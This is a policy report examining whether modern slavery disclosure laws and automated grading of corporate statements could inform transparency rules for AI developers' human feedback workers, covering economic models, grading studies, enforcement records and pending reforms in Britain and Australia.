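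### Publishing efforts or publishing findings

Kalkanci and Plambeck study a duty to publish findings, whereas many existing laws mainly require companies to describe their efforts. Wong and colleagues examine both duties. In their model, a company can pay for an investigation that may produce proof of its supplier's conduct, and the market values the company based on what the market can observe.

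In another invented example, investors value a developer at 10 if its vendor treats workers well and at 6 if it does not. The two cases are equally likely, and an investigation produces proof half the time.

With no duties, investors who expect the developer to investigate are suspicious of silence, because it could mean that the investigation failed or that it found a bad vendor. Only a third of silent developers have good vendors, so investors value a silent developer at about 7.3. A developer that investigates has a one in four chance of proving its vendor is good and being valued at 10, which raises its average value to 8. Investigating therefore adds about 0.7, and the developer will do it if it costs less than that.

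Now suppose the developer must publish any proof it finds. Investors no longer treat silence as a sign of bad news, so they value a silent developer at 8. A developer that investigates is valued at 10, 6 or 8, which still averages 8, but it has also paid for the investigation. A duty to publish only what it did to investigate, and not what it found, has the same effect. The developer can show that it didn't investigate, and investors still value it at 8, so it saves the cost of investigating.

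However, if the developer already knows how its vendor behaves but cannot prove it, Wong and colleagues find that requiring disclosure of both efforts and findings works best. A developer with a good vendor can publicly pay for a thorough investigation. A developer with a bad vendor that did the same would risk having to publish proof against itself, so investors can treat the spending as evidence that the vendor is good.

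This distinction matters for human feedback because developers probably know much more about the data than about subcontracted workers' pay. In a 2013 KPMG survey that Wong and colleagues cite, 49% of 335 manufacturing executives admitted that their companies knew little about suppliers beyond the first tier. Compulsory disclosure should therefore work better for the data half of a report than for the labour half. However, Wong and colleagues consider a policymaker who only wants to inform the market, and better information may not lead to better pay.

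Suppliers react to disclosure as well. *Combating child labor* (Cho, Fang and colleagues, 2019) models a multinational that decides how much to pay a supplier and how thoroughly to inspect it, and a supplier that decides whether to use cheaper child labour. A high price deters the supplier because it has more to lose if the buyer ends the contract. A medium price can also deter it, but only if the supplier knows that inspections are thorough, which it can learn from credible disclosure. Disclosure can backfire if the multinational offers a low price and reveals that it inspects very little, because the supplier then knows it can use child labour with little risk.

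In this model, even making inspections cheaper can increase child labour, because a buyer may stop paying the high price that prevented it and rely instead on inspections that miss some of it. For human feedback, this suggests that a developer should report what it pays its vendors alongside its inspection policy, since an impressive audit programme would be less reassuring if the vendor's fee were too low to cover a decent wage.

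Publishing suppliers' names can also hurt the buyer that discloses them, because other buyers may then contract with those suppliers, according to a Georgia Tech summary of related work by Kalkanci and Plambeck. Developers competing for scarce specialists would therefore have some reason to resist naming the vendors that found those specialists, even if the vendors treated workers well.

### How reports can reward appearances

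Hess worries more about reports full of useless information. He mainly criticizes the general sustainability report, which covers a company's social and environmental performance for every kind of reader and gives the company wide choice over what to include.

Part of the problem is that companies tend to report what is easiest to count, such as the share of employees with human rights training, which reveals little about whether the training worked. Other figures are ambiguous. A mining company may receive few complaints from indigenous people because it respects their rights, or because the local government stops them from complaining. A low number of complaints from raters who have signed non-disclosure agreements would be equally hard to interpret.

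Companies can also gain credit without changing much. One study that Hess cites compared 23 sustainability reports from energy and mining companies with 116 significant negative news events about those companies, and found little or no mention of 90% of the events. Another found that paying for an outside check was not associated with better reports, while a third found that it was associated with a better environmental reputation. Bad faith explains part of this, but Hess also thinks many companies publish such reports because their peers do. He describes one company that cut short its discussions with outside groups so that it could include the discussions in that year's report.

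Much of this evidence concerns voluntary reports and environmental matters, so it bears only indirectly on a disclosure law for human feedback labour. Hess expects human rights reporting to be harder to get right, since companies can measure emissions more accurately than respect for rights.

He recommends narrower duties that focus on one issue, industry, country or audience and leave companies little choice about what to report. Readers could then compare companies with each other and over time. For human feedback, such a duty might prescribe a single way to calculate hourly pay that counts unpaid time spent waiting and training. Otherwise one developer could report the advertised rate and another the average payment per hour of logged work, and readers couldn't tell which paid better.

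Hess would write the rules for shareholders, who have the resources to analyse the information and some power over management. He concedes that most shareholders may care only about the business case. That is a serious weakness for the labour half of a report, because an investor could see low pay for raters as good cost control. That investor would have more reason to worry if hurried raters had produced a model's safety scores.

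Narrow rules are not enough on their own. Hess considers the British and Californian laws weak, despite their narrow focus, because they do not require companies to investigate. He wants governments to require due diligence as well as disclosure, as France did. In the first example above, the due diligence requirement would correspond to adding the penalty of 0.5.

### Slower effects and testable predictions

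Disclosure laws may also work without an immediate reaction from investors or customers. Mares (2018), in *Corporate transparency regulations*, asks whether such laws are "a hollow victory" and separates effects inside the company from effects outside it, and direct effects from more remote ones. In a company that buys human feedback, a purchasing manager might discover unpaid training while drafting the statement, which would be a direct internal effect. A more remote one might be a clause on training pay in the next round of contracts. Outside the company, a union could use a vendor's name to bring a complaint straight away, while years of empty statements might persuade legislators to pass a stricter law. Australia's move from compulsory statements in 2018 to a proposed criminal offence in 2026 is consistent with this remote external effect, though the sequence alone does not show that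 the statements caused the change.

Researchers can test several of these predictions. If outside pressure works, conditions should improve more at suppliers of companies covered by a disclosure law than at suppliers of similar companies that are not covered. If Kalkanci and Plambeck are right, covered companies should investigate their suppliers less after the law takes effect, unless harm is expensive for them. A good test needs evidence that the buyer does not control, such as government inspections or workers' accounts, because the number of problems in company statements falls both when suppliers improve and when buyers stop looking.

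Hess's argument implies that, unless the law prescribes what reports must contain, they will get longer without becoming more specific or easier to compare. If Wong and colleagues are right, disclosure duties should draw more information from companies that already know their suppliers well than from companies with long and obscure supply chains. The more remote effects that Mares describes could take years to appear, so a study that ends a year or two after a law takes effect might miss them.

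## Studies that read and graded modern slavery statements

Most research on modern slavery laws starts with the statements, because companies have to publish them and anyone can collect them. Researchers turn the law's criteria into questions, check each statement against them and count how many companies pass, so the results depend heavily on what counts as a pass.

"Compliance" can mean that a company published a statement at all. It can also mean that the statement met formal requirements, such as a director's signature and some mention of every compulsory topic, or that it contained specific information about what the company found or did.

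### Compliance on paper

Birkey and colleagues, in *Mandated Social Disclosure*, studied 105 listed retailers covered by California's disclosure law. They searched the retailers' websites in the first ten days of January 2012, just after the law took effect, and found disclosures from 87 companies (83%). Of these 87, 78 had something on all five topics in the law, but 43 lacked the compulsory link on the homepage. At most 44 of the 105 retailers (42%) therefore complied in full.

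To measure the substance of the disclosures, the researchers gave one point for a general mention of a topic and two for extensive detail, for a maximum of ten. Companies that disclosed averaged 5.67, little more than they would get for a general mention of each topic. Fifty of them gave no extensive detail on any topic, and only eight gave extensive detail on supplier audits. The success rate is therefore 83%, 42% or 35%, depending on whether success means publishing a disclosure, complying, or giving extensive detail on at least one topic. Clothing and footwear retailers, whose factories had drawn the most criticism, were more likely to disclose and gave more detail. Outside pressure may well explain this, but fuller disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that their suppliers treated workers better.

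Birkey and colleagues also examined share prices around two dates in 2010, when the state Senate passed the bill and when the governor signed it. They added up each retailer's returns over three days around each date and subtracted the return on a New York Stock Exchange index. The retailers lost 2.29% on average relative to the market. The loss was 3.22% for clothing and footwear companies and 1.44% for the rest. Investors apparently expected the law to cost companies money, which fits poorly with Kalkanci and Plambeck's prediction that a disclosure duty raises a buyer's market value. But California's law mainly requires companies to disclose their efforts rather than their findings, so it isn't a direct test of that model. Unrelated bad news for retailers on those days could also account for some of the fall, because the comparison was with the whole market.

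Estimates of how many companies fail to report in Britain vary widely. *Modern Slavery Act: Five Years of Reporting* (2021) put the share at 40%. The *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, put it at more than a third. The Financial Reporting Council's *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022) found that only around one company in ten had no statement, but it looked at listed companies, which have more lawyers and face more scrutiny than a private firm just above the turnover threshold.

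The formal requirements are easier to check now that the British government runs an online registry. Its search page, *Find modern slavery statements*, shows how many of six recommended topics each company covered, but a topic counts the same whether the company gave a page of audit results or one empty sentence. Mahmoud Gad and Steven Young of Lancaster University studied 100 companies listed in London. According to the Pentland Centre's *Transforming Tomorrow* (2025), 39% gave performance indicators and explained why they had chosen them. Only 25% disclosed how they had performed against those indicators.

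Gad and Young have since built software that uses Google's Gemini models to grade statements. *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* (Gad and Young, 2026) reports its scores for the statements of Britain's largest listed companies that were available in March 2025. The statements averaged almost 90% for disclosure (policies, governance and commitments) and 37% for due diligence (evidence that a company had put its policies into practice and dealt with the results). Technology companies had the lowest due diligence average of any sector, at 22%, and only one of the 18 scored above 40%. Makers and sellers of everyday consumer goods, which investors have pressed hardest, averaged 59%.

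The true due diligence scores may be lower still. Gad, Elhabbash and Young, in *Anti-Slavery Intelligence (ASI)*, compared the software's answers with those of human experts on 95 statements. On due diligence, the experts agreed with only 64% of the passes the software awarded, while the software found 84% of the passes the experts awarded, so it awarded about 30% more passes than they did. If it made the same errors across the whole group, experts would have given an average nearer 28% than 37%. The gap between the disclosure and due diligence scores would hardly change, because the software also awarded somewhat too many passes on disclosure.

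The experts came from CCLA, an investment manager that publishes its own yearly gradings. CCLA (2026) gave UK companies an average of 59.6%, compared with 45% for a group made up mainly of the 100 largest companies listed outside the UK that sell goods or services in Britain. That group probably includes several big AI developers, since CCLA chose it by market value. Only five companies in it reached the top tier. CCLA's scores combine legal compliance with voluntary efforts to find, fix and prevent slavery, so a company with 45% may have met every legal requirement or missed several.

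### Whether statements improve

In Australia, a group of academics and campaigners graded largely the same companies two years running. Dinshaw's *Paper Promises* covered the first statements of 102 companies that bought from four sectors with well-known risks: clothing from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand, and fresh produce from Australia itself. *Broken Promises* (Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) assessed the second statements of 95 of them. Assessors gave each company 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of 63 indicators, and a second assessor reviewed the scores. Three of the 95, which had confirmed that they submitted nothing on time, scored zero.

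| Share of companies that | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed every compulsory criterion | 23% | 34% |
| Reported training for staff and managers | 58% | 83% |
| Had a slavery policy for suppliers | 52% | 65% |
| Reported human rights due diligence on new suppliers | 25% | 26% |
| Described responsible purchasing, such as prompt payment | 19% | 20% |
| Had a dated plan for suppliers to pay a living wage | 2% | 2% |

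The average score rose from 37% to 44%. Most of the improvement was in things a company can produce at head office, while practices that would cost a buyer money hardly changed. Hess predicted something close to this for reports whose contents the law does not specify. A developer that followed the same pattern would soon have a supplier code and an online course for its purchasing staff, but would still give its raters 15 minutes per task.

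Dinshaw and colleagues judged that only about 8% of the second statements substantially repeated the first without improvement. Broken commitments were a bigger problem. The first statements contained 532 commitments for the following year, and for 56% of them, the assessors found no sign that the company had followed through. The assessors relied on the second statement alone, so some companies may have acted without reporting it. But about a third of the commitments were vague, and a promise of "ongoing engagement with supplier groups" is almost impossible to break. Excluding the vague commitments raises the unfulfilled share to 64%.

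The Australian government's own review found better compliance than Dinshaw and colleagues did. It covered all published statements and found that the share failing to meet the legal criteria fell from 41% in the first year to 28% in the second. Dinshaw and colleagues studied high-risk sectors, which may explain part of the difference. Officials may also have graded more leniently, but they publish only totals, so nobody outside government can compare the two sets of judgements company by company.

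Companies often left out the risks readers would most expect to see. Of those buying clothes from China, 72% did not mention possible Uyghur forced labour in their second statement, though the press had covered it for years. A US import ban was in force by the time the report appeared. Dinshaw and colleagues accept that some companies had political or commercial reasons for not mentioning it.

A high grade is also poor evidence of good conduct. Ansell, which sells protective gloves, came first in its sector and sixth overall. In August 2022, former workers at one of its Malaysian suppliers sued Ansell and another buyer in a US court. They alleged that the supplier had taken their passports, made them work more than 12 hours a day and paid them late or only in part, and that the buyers knew or should have known. The court had made no findings when the report came out. The grade could not show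 whether the allegations were true, because the assessors did not check whether companies did what they described. Monash University (2025) likewise warns that its ratings of Australia's 100 largest listed companies assess the quality of disclosure, not a company's actual risk.

In Britain, CCLA reports that average scores rose gradually over three years. It responded by revising its criteria to keep stretching companies. This makes sense for an investor trying to raise standards, but scores from before and after the change won't be directly comparable.

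### Labelling statements sentence by sentence

Grading statements by hand is slow. For one project of the Catholic Archdiocese of Sydney, seventy interns spent more than 5,000 hours reading 1,500 statements, over three hours for each. In *AIMS.AU*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) present a dataset for training software that could help. It contains 5,731 Australian statements from 2019 to 2023, with more than 800,000 labelled sentences.

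The labels record whether a sentence contains information that the Australian Act requires. Bora and colleagues turned the Act's criteria into eleven questions and wrote instructions on what to accept as an answer, illustrated with invented sentences. One that names outsourced cleaning, catering and security as areas of higher risk counts as a description of risk. Another, "Modern slavery has the potential to exist in the technology sector", is too vague to count. A company that admits it has not mapped part of its supply chain still gets credit for describing the chain.

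Human feedback workers did most of the labelling. A private company recruited them, mainly university students and graduates, and they trained on 20 statements that the researchers had labelled. One worker per statement answered the three simplest questions, which concern the reporting company's identity, the board's approval and the signature. For the other eight, two workers read each statement separately, and a third corrected the labels if the first two differed too much. The budget did not cover long documents, so workers answered these eight questions only for the 4,657 statements under 15 pages. The instructions for the three simplest questions had to be corrected, and the workers had to relabel about 1,000 statements.

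To measure agreement, the researchers divided the number of sentences that both workers had selected by the number that at least one had selected. If each worker picks ten sentences and seven are the same, the score is 7/13, or 0.54. The share of all sentences on which they agreed would be much higher, because both workers leave most sentences unmarked. The average score across the eight questions was 0.73. The trained workers agreed most about consultation with subsidiaries (0.94) and least about what the company had done to reduce its risks (0.53), which is what most readers of a modern slavery statement would want to know.

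Agreement was an unreliable measure of quality. Some statements had high agreement scores even though the workers had missed a lot of relevant text. The researchers eventually encouraged lower agreement on difficult statements, so that workers would select more sentences that might be relevant. A developer that had to publish agreement rates for its oversight data could be tempted to push for higher agreement, since a low rate would look bad even when it came from careful work on hard questions.

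The project also shows that a well-meaning buyer may not know what workers are paid. Bora and colleagues required the labelling company to accept contract terms on modern slavery and fair treatment. They estimated that the company received at least $18 per hour of labelling, and believed the workers earned a fair wage after the company's costs. But they did not know the actual wage, and were still asking the company for a better estimate when they wrote their paper.

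The paper includes a fictitious statement by an AI company, marked up to show which sentences answer which questions. The imaginary company lists electronics factories, outsourced IT support, and maintenance and logistics contractors as its risks, but doesn't mention anyone who labels data. A real developer could leave out the same workers and still do well on every criterion.

The researchers then tested language models on 50 statements that three experts had labelled together. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of selected sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.44 when given only written instructions, and 0.60 when it also received about 100 words of surrounding text. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 0.16 from instructions alone. After fine-tuning, or further training,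 on the hired workers' labels, it scored 0.69, or 0.72 with the surrounding text.

Even the fine-tuned model's scores varied widely. When given the surrounding text, it scored 0.93 at finding the board's approval, 0.67 on actions to reduce risk, and 0.50 on how companies assess whether those actions work. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do considerably better. But if two trained people select different sentences, even a better model cannot match both of them.

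### The same questions in three countries

*AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) applied nine of the eleven questions to 50 British and 50 Canadian statements and compared them with 50 Australian ones. For some of the topics, the table gives the share of statements with at least one relevant sentence.

| Topic | Australia | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains | 96% | 90% | 75% |
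| Risks | 92% | 96% | 55% |
| Actions to reduce risk | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remediation | 50% | 82% | 45% |
| Whether the actions work | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| Board approval | 98% | 52% | 51% |

Companies seem to write more about a topic when the law requires it. A description of risks is compulsory in Australia and Canada but optional in Britain, where barely half the statements had one. Canadian companies wrote about remediation far more often than British and Australian companies did, and *AIMSCheck* attributes this to Canada's rule on vulnerable families' lost income. This suggests that a disclosure law for human feedback would have to require facts such as vendors' names and hourly pay, because few developers would volunteer them. A legal requirement is not always enough, though. All three laws require the board's approval, but only about half of the British and Canadian statements mentioned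 it.

The samples are small, and the researchers left out British and Canadian statements longer than 200 sentences. The companies also differ between countries in ways unrelated to the law. The standard was low too, since a statement needed only one relevant sentence to pass on a topic. Every statement in all three countries passed on actions to reduce risk, while British companies scored 37% on that topic under Gad and Young's stricter test for due diligence.

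*AIMSCheck* also separates what a company has done from what it plans to do and what it admits it has not done. Admissions made up only 0.66% of sentences in the British set and 2.76% in the Canadian one. One company wrote that it gave no training on forced or child labour but intended to offer some. A count of topics would treat that sentence like a description of a working training programme, while a score for action would treat it as if the company had said nothing, so neither gives the company a reason to be candid.

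*Broken Promises* reports that the share of companies disclosing an allegation or a case of modern slavery rose from 8% to 14%, and reasonably counts this as progress. Ordinary readers may judge such disclosures more harshly. Suppose one developer reports that a vendor left 400 raters unpaid for their training, and that it has so far repaid half of them. Its competitor publishes a polished policy but has never looked for unpaid work. Only the first developer has given journalists a problem to report.

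### Automated reading and writing for the machine

*AIMSCheck* gives the expected number of statements as about 12,000 a year in Britain, 6,000 in Canada and 3,000 in Australia. At the Sydney interns' pace, reading one year's statements would take around 70,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 40 people. Gad's software takes about five minutes per statement. In the Transforming Tomorrow podcast *AI as a Force for Good in Modern Slavery Reporting*, Gad described grading roughly 850 statements from 400 listed companies in a day.

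Gad also warned against simply asking a chatbot to score a statement, because the model applies its own criteria and the score changes from one attempt to the next. The Lancaster software uses written guidance for each criterion, looks up facts such as company numbers in official registers, and stores the passages behind every score so that people can check them. The Future Society and the anti-slavery organisation Walk Free had earlier tried to analyse 16,000 British statements, but according to Bora and colleagues, the existing human labels were too poor to learn from.

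Regulators could use such software to check every statement for missing signatures or topics and for text copied from the year before. They could also use it to track each company's promises from year to year, as Dinshaw and colleagues did by hand. But neither software nor a human reader can tell from the statement alone whether an audit took place.

Companies may also change how they write once they know a machine is reading. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this in American financial filings in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*. Automated downloads of these filings grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, and many algorithms came to rely on it. Companies with many machine readers then began to avoid those words more than other companies did. In a summary of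 the work, Cao and colleagues warn that such feedback could lead to manipulation.

Companies can run the grading software on their own modern slavery statements. The Lancaster tool gives each company a list of recommended improvements, and Gad and Young invite companies to score their own statements. TISCreport's *Modern Slavery Act statement AI audit* offers a similar service. Gad and Young argue that companies often do more than their statements reflect. If so, the advice would make the statements more accurate. But a company that had done nothing could also follow the advice, using a chatbot to redraft its statement and the tool to grade each draft in five minutes, until one passed.

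Human advice poses the same difficulty. Unseen's *what the 2025 CCLA Modern Slavery UK benchmark reveals* reports that 92% of the companies that worked with Unseen, an anti-slavery charity, in 2024 improved their CCLA score. The charity attributes this to real progress and may be right, but better-written statements would also have raised the scores.

Machine reading could also improve disclosure. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper on AI in financial research, cites a study in which companies gave more detail after a new rule made their disclosures easier to process. It also warns that a model can find a disclosed fact without the fact affecting its judgement. An investor's AI system might find a developer's figure for raters' pay and still make the same recommendation it would have made without it.

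A company can easily tailor a paragraph about its commitment to fair work to score well with a grader, and nobody can prove the paragraph false. A standard figure for raters' hourly pay at each vendor would be harder to fake, because software could compare it with the vendor's advertised rates and raters could compare it with their payslips. Requiring this figure would fit the narrow duties that Hess recommends.

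## Enforcement records and official reviews

A rule requiring developers to publish raters' hourly pay would achieve little if they could ignore it or invent the figure without consequence. Companies covered by the modern slavery disclosure laws have mostly been able to do both. Some publish no statement, some publish one with almost nothing in it, and others may make false claims. A regulator can deal with missing statements if it has a list of the companies covered and is willing to fine them. Empty or false statements are harder to deal with because someone has to read them critically and obtain evidence that the company did not choose.

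### Powers that governments rarely use

The British government can seek an injunction against a company that publishes nothing. *Forced Labour in UK Supply Chains* (2025), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, states that the government had never done so by July 2025. Many companies were failing to report, but the government mostly sent reminders. In 2018 the Home Office wrote to the heads of about 17,000 businesses, and it later opened the online registry, which is still voluntary. Academics at De Montfort University told the committee's inquiry that companies do not fear enforcement because it does not happen in practice.

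Only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach of the state's disclosure law. The office wrote to companies in 2015 asking them to show how they complied, but has apparently taken none of them to court. Customers' own lawsuits have not made up for this. That same year, a federal judge dismissed a claim that Nestlé should have told buyers of its cat food about likely forced labour among its fish suppliers. The judge reasoned that California had already decided how much companies must disclose about forced labour, so Nestlé was not liable for failing to disclose more. A weak disclosure law for human feedback could protect developers from similar claims.

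No Australian minister had used the power to name companies by the time of a statutory review in 2023. Officials relied on guidance, feedback to companies and the public register. Canada's fines took effect only in 2024, and no prosecution had become public by the end of the second reporting round in 2025. It is too early to conclude that the Canadian penalty is ineffective, though even the maximum fine would be a minor expense for a large developer.

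### What the reviews found

John McMillan, who led the Australian review, found no hard evidence that the Act had yet caused meaningful change for people in modern slavery. He recommended halving the revenue threshold to A$50 million, requiring companies to have a due diligence system, and penalising those that failed to report or gave false information. In December 2024 the government accepted 25 of the 30 recommendations in full, in part or in principle, but only "noted" the one to lower the threshold.

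British reviewers had made similar complaints for years. The government's independent review of 2019, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, recorded that businesses and civil society generally agreed that weak enforcement and confusion about the duty were core reasons for poor and missing statements. That July the government opened a consultation on civil penalties, the areas that statements must cover and a single reporting deadline. It received 724 responses but did not put penalties into a bill until 2026.

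A House of Lords committee examined many of the same issues in 2024 and concluded that Britain had fallen behind other countries. It called for standard guidance and clear rules on what a statement must cover. In reply, the government promised to work on the guidance and the registry but kept the registry voluntary, according to Linklaters' *UK government responds to House of Lords select committee report*.

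The Joint Committee's 2025 inquiry dealt with empty and false statements as well as missing ones. The committee objected that a company can comply by reporting that it took no steps, and that companies need not provide evidence for their claims. It also doubted that customers would punish bad conduct. In July 2020 the press reported very unsafe conditions in Leicester factories that supplied the clothing company Boohoo, yet Boohoo's sales that year beat expectations by £68.1 million. Lockdowns were pushing shoppers online at the time, which weakens the example, but it still gives some reason to doubt that chatbot users would boycott a developer over its raters' pay.

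Most of the inquiry's evidence was testimony from campaigners, businesses, lawyers and officials. They knew how the law operated, but few could measure its effect on workers. The inquiry also covered only the supply chains of goods, not services such as rating answers.

The committee recommended penalties for failing to report, an end to the "no steps" option, compulsory due diligence with fines linked to turnover, and a new route for victims to sue. It added that a company should not necessarily be punished for finding forced labour, since an effective search can be expected to find some, and that the breach could be failing to act on the finding. This would weaken the incentive for buyers not to look, which worried Kalkanci and Plambeck. The government's October 2025 reply mostly pointed to a review of responsible business conduct already under way, according to *Government respond to Forced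 Labour inquiry*, a note from the BRC, the British retailers' trade body.

### Where reform stands in late 2026

Britain now has two reforms in progress. The first is part of an immigration and asylum bill introduced in June 2026, which Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026) summarises. The second is a due diligence law that the Business Secretary announced on 4 November, as Reynolds (2026) sets out in *Responsible Business Conduct*.

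| | Act today | Bill as introduced | Planned due diligence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Companies with a turnover of £36 million or more | The same, plus larger public bodies | UK companies with over £350 million in worldwide turnover; foreign companies with over £350 million in UK turnover |
| Main duty | Publish steps, or state that there were none | Cover six topics, explaining any on which the company took no steps | Identify, assess and address human rights abuses and labour exploitation |
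| Check on accuracy | None | Signatory declares the statement accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief | Not yet announced |
| Sanction | Injunction | Fine of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher | Withdrawal of goods made with forced labour; others not yet announced |

A developer with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of up to £100 million under the Bill. That would be a big change from the existing remedy, an injunction that has not been used, although British data protection law already allows fines of 4% of turnover. Ministers would first have to make regulations to bring the fines into force. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) show that the Bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November still containing clauses on content and enforcement.

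The Bill mainly addresses the failure to file. In BIICL's *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, a briefing from a British legal research institute, Sofia Gonzalez De Aguinaga expects more organisations to publish statements but doubts that the content will improve much. The accuracy declaration is also weak, because a director who never asked what the raters earn can truthfully declare that, to the best of their knowledge, nothing in the statement is wrong.

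The planned due diligence law looks more promising for human feedback workers. It would cover services as well as goods, and "labour exploitation" could include practices well short of slavery, such as unpaid training or waiting time. But the one sanction announced so far applies only to goods. A regulator could use it to order a shop to stop selling a phone made with forced labour, but not to withdraw a chatbot whose raters had worked under threat. Reynolds gives no date for the law and promises to put action ahead of unnecessary paperwork, so outsiders may learn little from it about the data.

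In Australia, the consultation on the proposed criminal offence has closed, and the government has not yet introduced a bill. *“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the government was also considering remedies for victims and deferred prosecution agreements, which let a company avoid trial by meeting agreed conditions.

Both governments were also under trade pressure, so the slow effects that Mares describes may not be the only reason they went further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026) notes that the US administration cited Britain's lack of safeguards in justifying new tariffs. BSS's *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat* (2026) links the Australian plan to similar pressure. Tariffs apply to imported goods,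 so this pressure gives governments little reason to think about data labelling.

### Regulators and courts in other countries

Norway's Consumer Authority enforces the Transparency Act and can order companies to comply and fine those that repeatedly break the rules. The public's right to question companies makes its job easier, because a refused or evasive answer gives it a specific complaint to investigate. A British official has to look for problems in thousands of annual statements without such complaints as a guide.

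Germany's supply chain office can demand documents, enter premises and impose fines. In 2023, lorry drivers working for a Polish haulier stopped work at a motorway service area in Gräfenhausen because they had not been paid, and the office questioned companies whose goods they had been carrying. Like many raters, the drivers were several contracts away from the companies that benefited from their work. Their protest alerted the office to a problem that an annual report might never have revealed. But the office has been instructed since September 2025 to pursue only serious violations, so even a regulator with strong powers can lose much of its effect before parliament changes the law.

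France relies on unions and campaign groups to bring cases. Only two disputes reached the courts in the law's first few years. In December 2023 a Paris court decided a case that a union brought against La Poste, the postal company, over the treatment of subcontracted workers. The court found the risk map in La Poste's vigilance plan too general to show which risks mattered most. It ordered the company to produce a more precise map and assess its subcontractors against it, but let the company choose its preventive measures. An appeal court upheld the decision in June 2025.

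La Poste had published a plan, which would have passed a British-style check for missing documents. French law requires a plan to be fit for its purpose, so the judges could reject this one for being empty. They did not establish whether conditions for the subcontracted workers had improved, and one successful case in more than six years is a weak record. The case does show that a court can enforce the quality of a disclosure as well as its existence.

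### What criminal liability changed

Britain has taken a much tougher approach to bribery, another supply chain problem. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit the company, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Modern Slavery Act, passed five years later, imposed a reporting duty but created no comparable offence, even though the government had initially considered modelling it on the Bribery Act.

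*Steering CSR Through Home State Regulation* (LeBaron and Rühmkorf, 2017) compared how 25 of Britain's largest listed companies dealt with bribery and forced labour. It used codes of conduct, supplier contracts, sustainability reports and other company policies collected in May 2016. All 25 companies used stricter language about bribery than about forced labour. At 92% of the companies, the requirements in codes and other supplier documents were stricter for bribery, and 80% reported on bribery more often and in more detail.

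Some companies' contracts and codes also treated bribery more seriously than forced labour. The drug company GSK banned forced labour in one clause of its purchasing terms but added an annex on bribery, which also covered how suppliers dealt with third parties. BP stated in its code that it did "not tolerate" bribery but would "seek to" act respectfully on human rights, including forced labour. Imperial Brands, a tobacco company whose industry has a high risk of forced labour, mentioned bribery 12 times in its code and forced labour once, on page 57 of 65.

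LeBaron and Rühmkorf tracked Vodafone's sustainability reports over time. The reports did not mention bribery in 2009 or 2010. They mentioned it three times in 2011, when the Bribery Act was about to take effect, 19 times in 2013 and 41 times in 2016. Mentions of forced labour rose only from five in 2013 to ten in 2016, and six of those ten were in the modern slavery statement. Vodafone's top lawyer also said that the Bribery Act had "kickstarted" the company's compliance work, which is better evidence than a word count.

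The comparison suggests that liability matters, but it cannot isolate its effect. Companies had almost five years to adapt to the Bribery Act and only about one to adapt to the Modern Slavery Act. American prosecutors had also been pursuing multinationals for bribery for years, and a company may find it easier to ban its agents from paying bribes than to discover how a distant supplier treats its staff. LeBaron and Rühmkorf hoped to use foreign companies as a comparison group, but found that the biggest ones usually fell under both Acts too. They call their study a "plausibility probe" and warn that a company's policies may differ from its practices.

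Government guidance on the Bribery Act advises companies to apply anti-bribery procedures to their direct suppliers and ask those suppliers to do the same with theirs. A developer that followed this advice would write to its main vendor and depend on that vendor to extend the procedures to raters hired by the vendor's staffing firm.

### Whether penalties make statements worse

Kelly reports that the Business Council of Australia objected to criminal penalties, arguing that they prioritise paperwork over fixing the problem. A related worry is that lawyers will take over the drafting of disclosures and remove anything specific enough to be wrong.

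The existing record counts against the strongest version of this argument. Dinshaw and colleagues and *AIMSCheck* found that British and Australian companies wrote vague or incomplete statements when they faced almost no risk of penalties. Companies wrote more and used firmer language when they could be prosecuted for bribery.

But much of what the companies wrote was rules for suppliers and descriptions of compliance programmes, which a lawyer can approve with little worry. LeBaron and Rühmkorf did not examine whether companies became more willing to admit finding bribes. The objection therefore remains plausible for admissions, the part of a report from which raters and auditors would learn most.

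If a developer risks a fine only for inaccuracy, its safest course is to write that there "may be a risk" of unpaid work among its vendors. Wielga (2025), in *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Laws’ Disclosure Requirements*, points out that "risk" can mean either that a harm might happen in future, or that it is already happening somewhere and the company does not know whether its own suppliers are involved. A developer could therefore report a risk for years without finding out whether its vendors' workers are going unpaid. Wielga also observes that many companies work out what they must do from what they must report. A developer would have to count unpaid training hours if it had to report the number at each vendor, but not if it only had to describe its approach to fair work.

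### What a regulator could detect in human feedback reports

A regulator could easily spot missing reports from large, well-known developers, but smaller buyers would be harder to find. A bank that paid a vendor to rate its customer service chatbot's answers might not think of itself as an AI developer. Vendors could solve much of this problem by giving the regulator their client lists in confidence.

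Empty reports would also be easy to catch if the law prescribed a form with boxes for each vendor's name, hourly pay, notice period and time allowed per task. Software could flag a blank box or a figure unchanged since the previous year. Someone who knows the work would need to read any free text about how a developer checks the quality of its data, because "We review a sample of ratings" might describe an expert rechecking one answer in ten or a manager glancing at a dashboard.

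False reports are the hardest to detect, but they are easier to detect for human feedback than for physical goods. A BBC producer told the Joint Committee about an investigation into whether tomatoes sold in Britain as Italian had come from China. After months of research and laboratory tests, the team still could not prove where the tomatoes had been grown. Rating work leaves a clearer trail, so a regulator with the power to demand vendors' task logs and payment records could check reported pay and time limits from an office.

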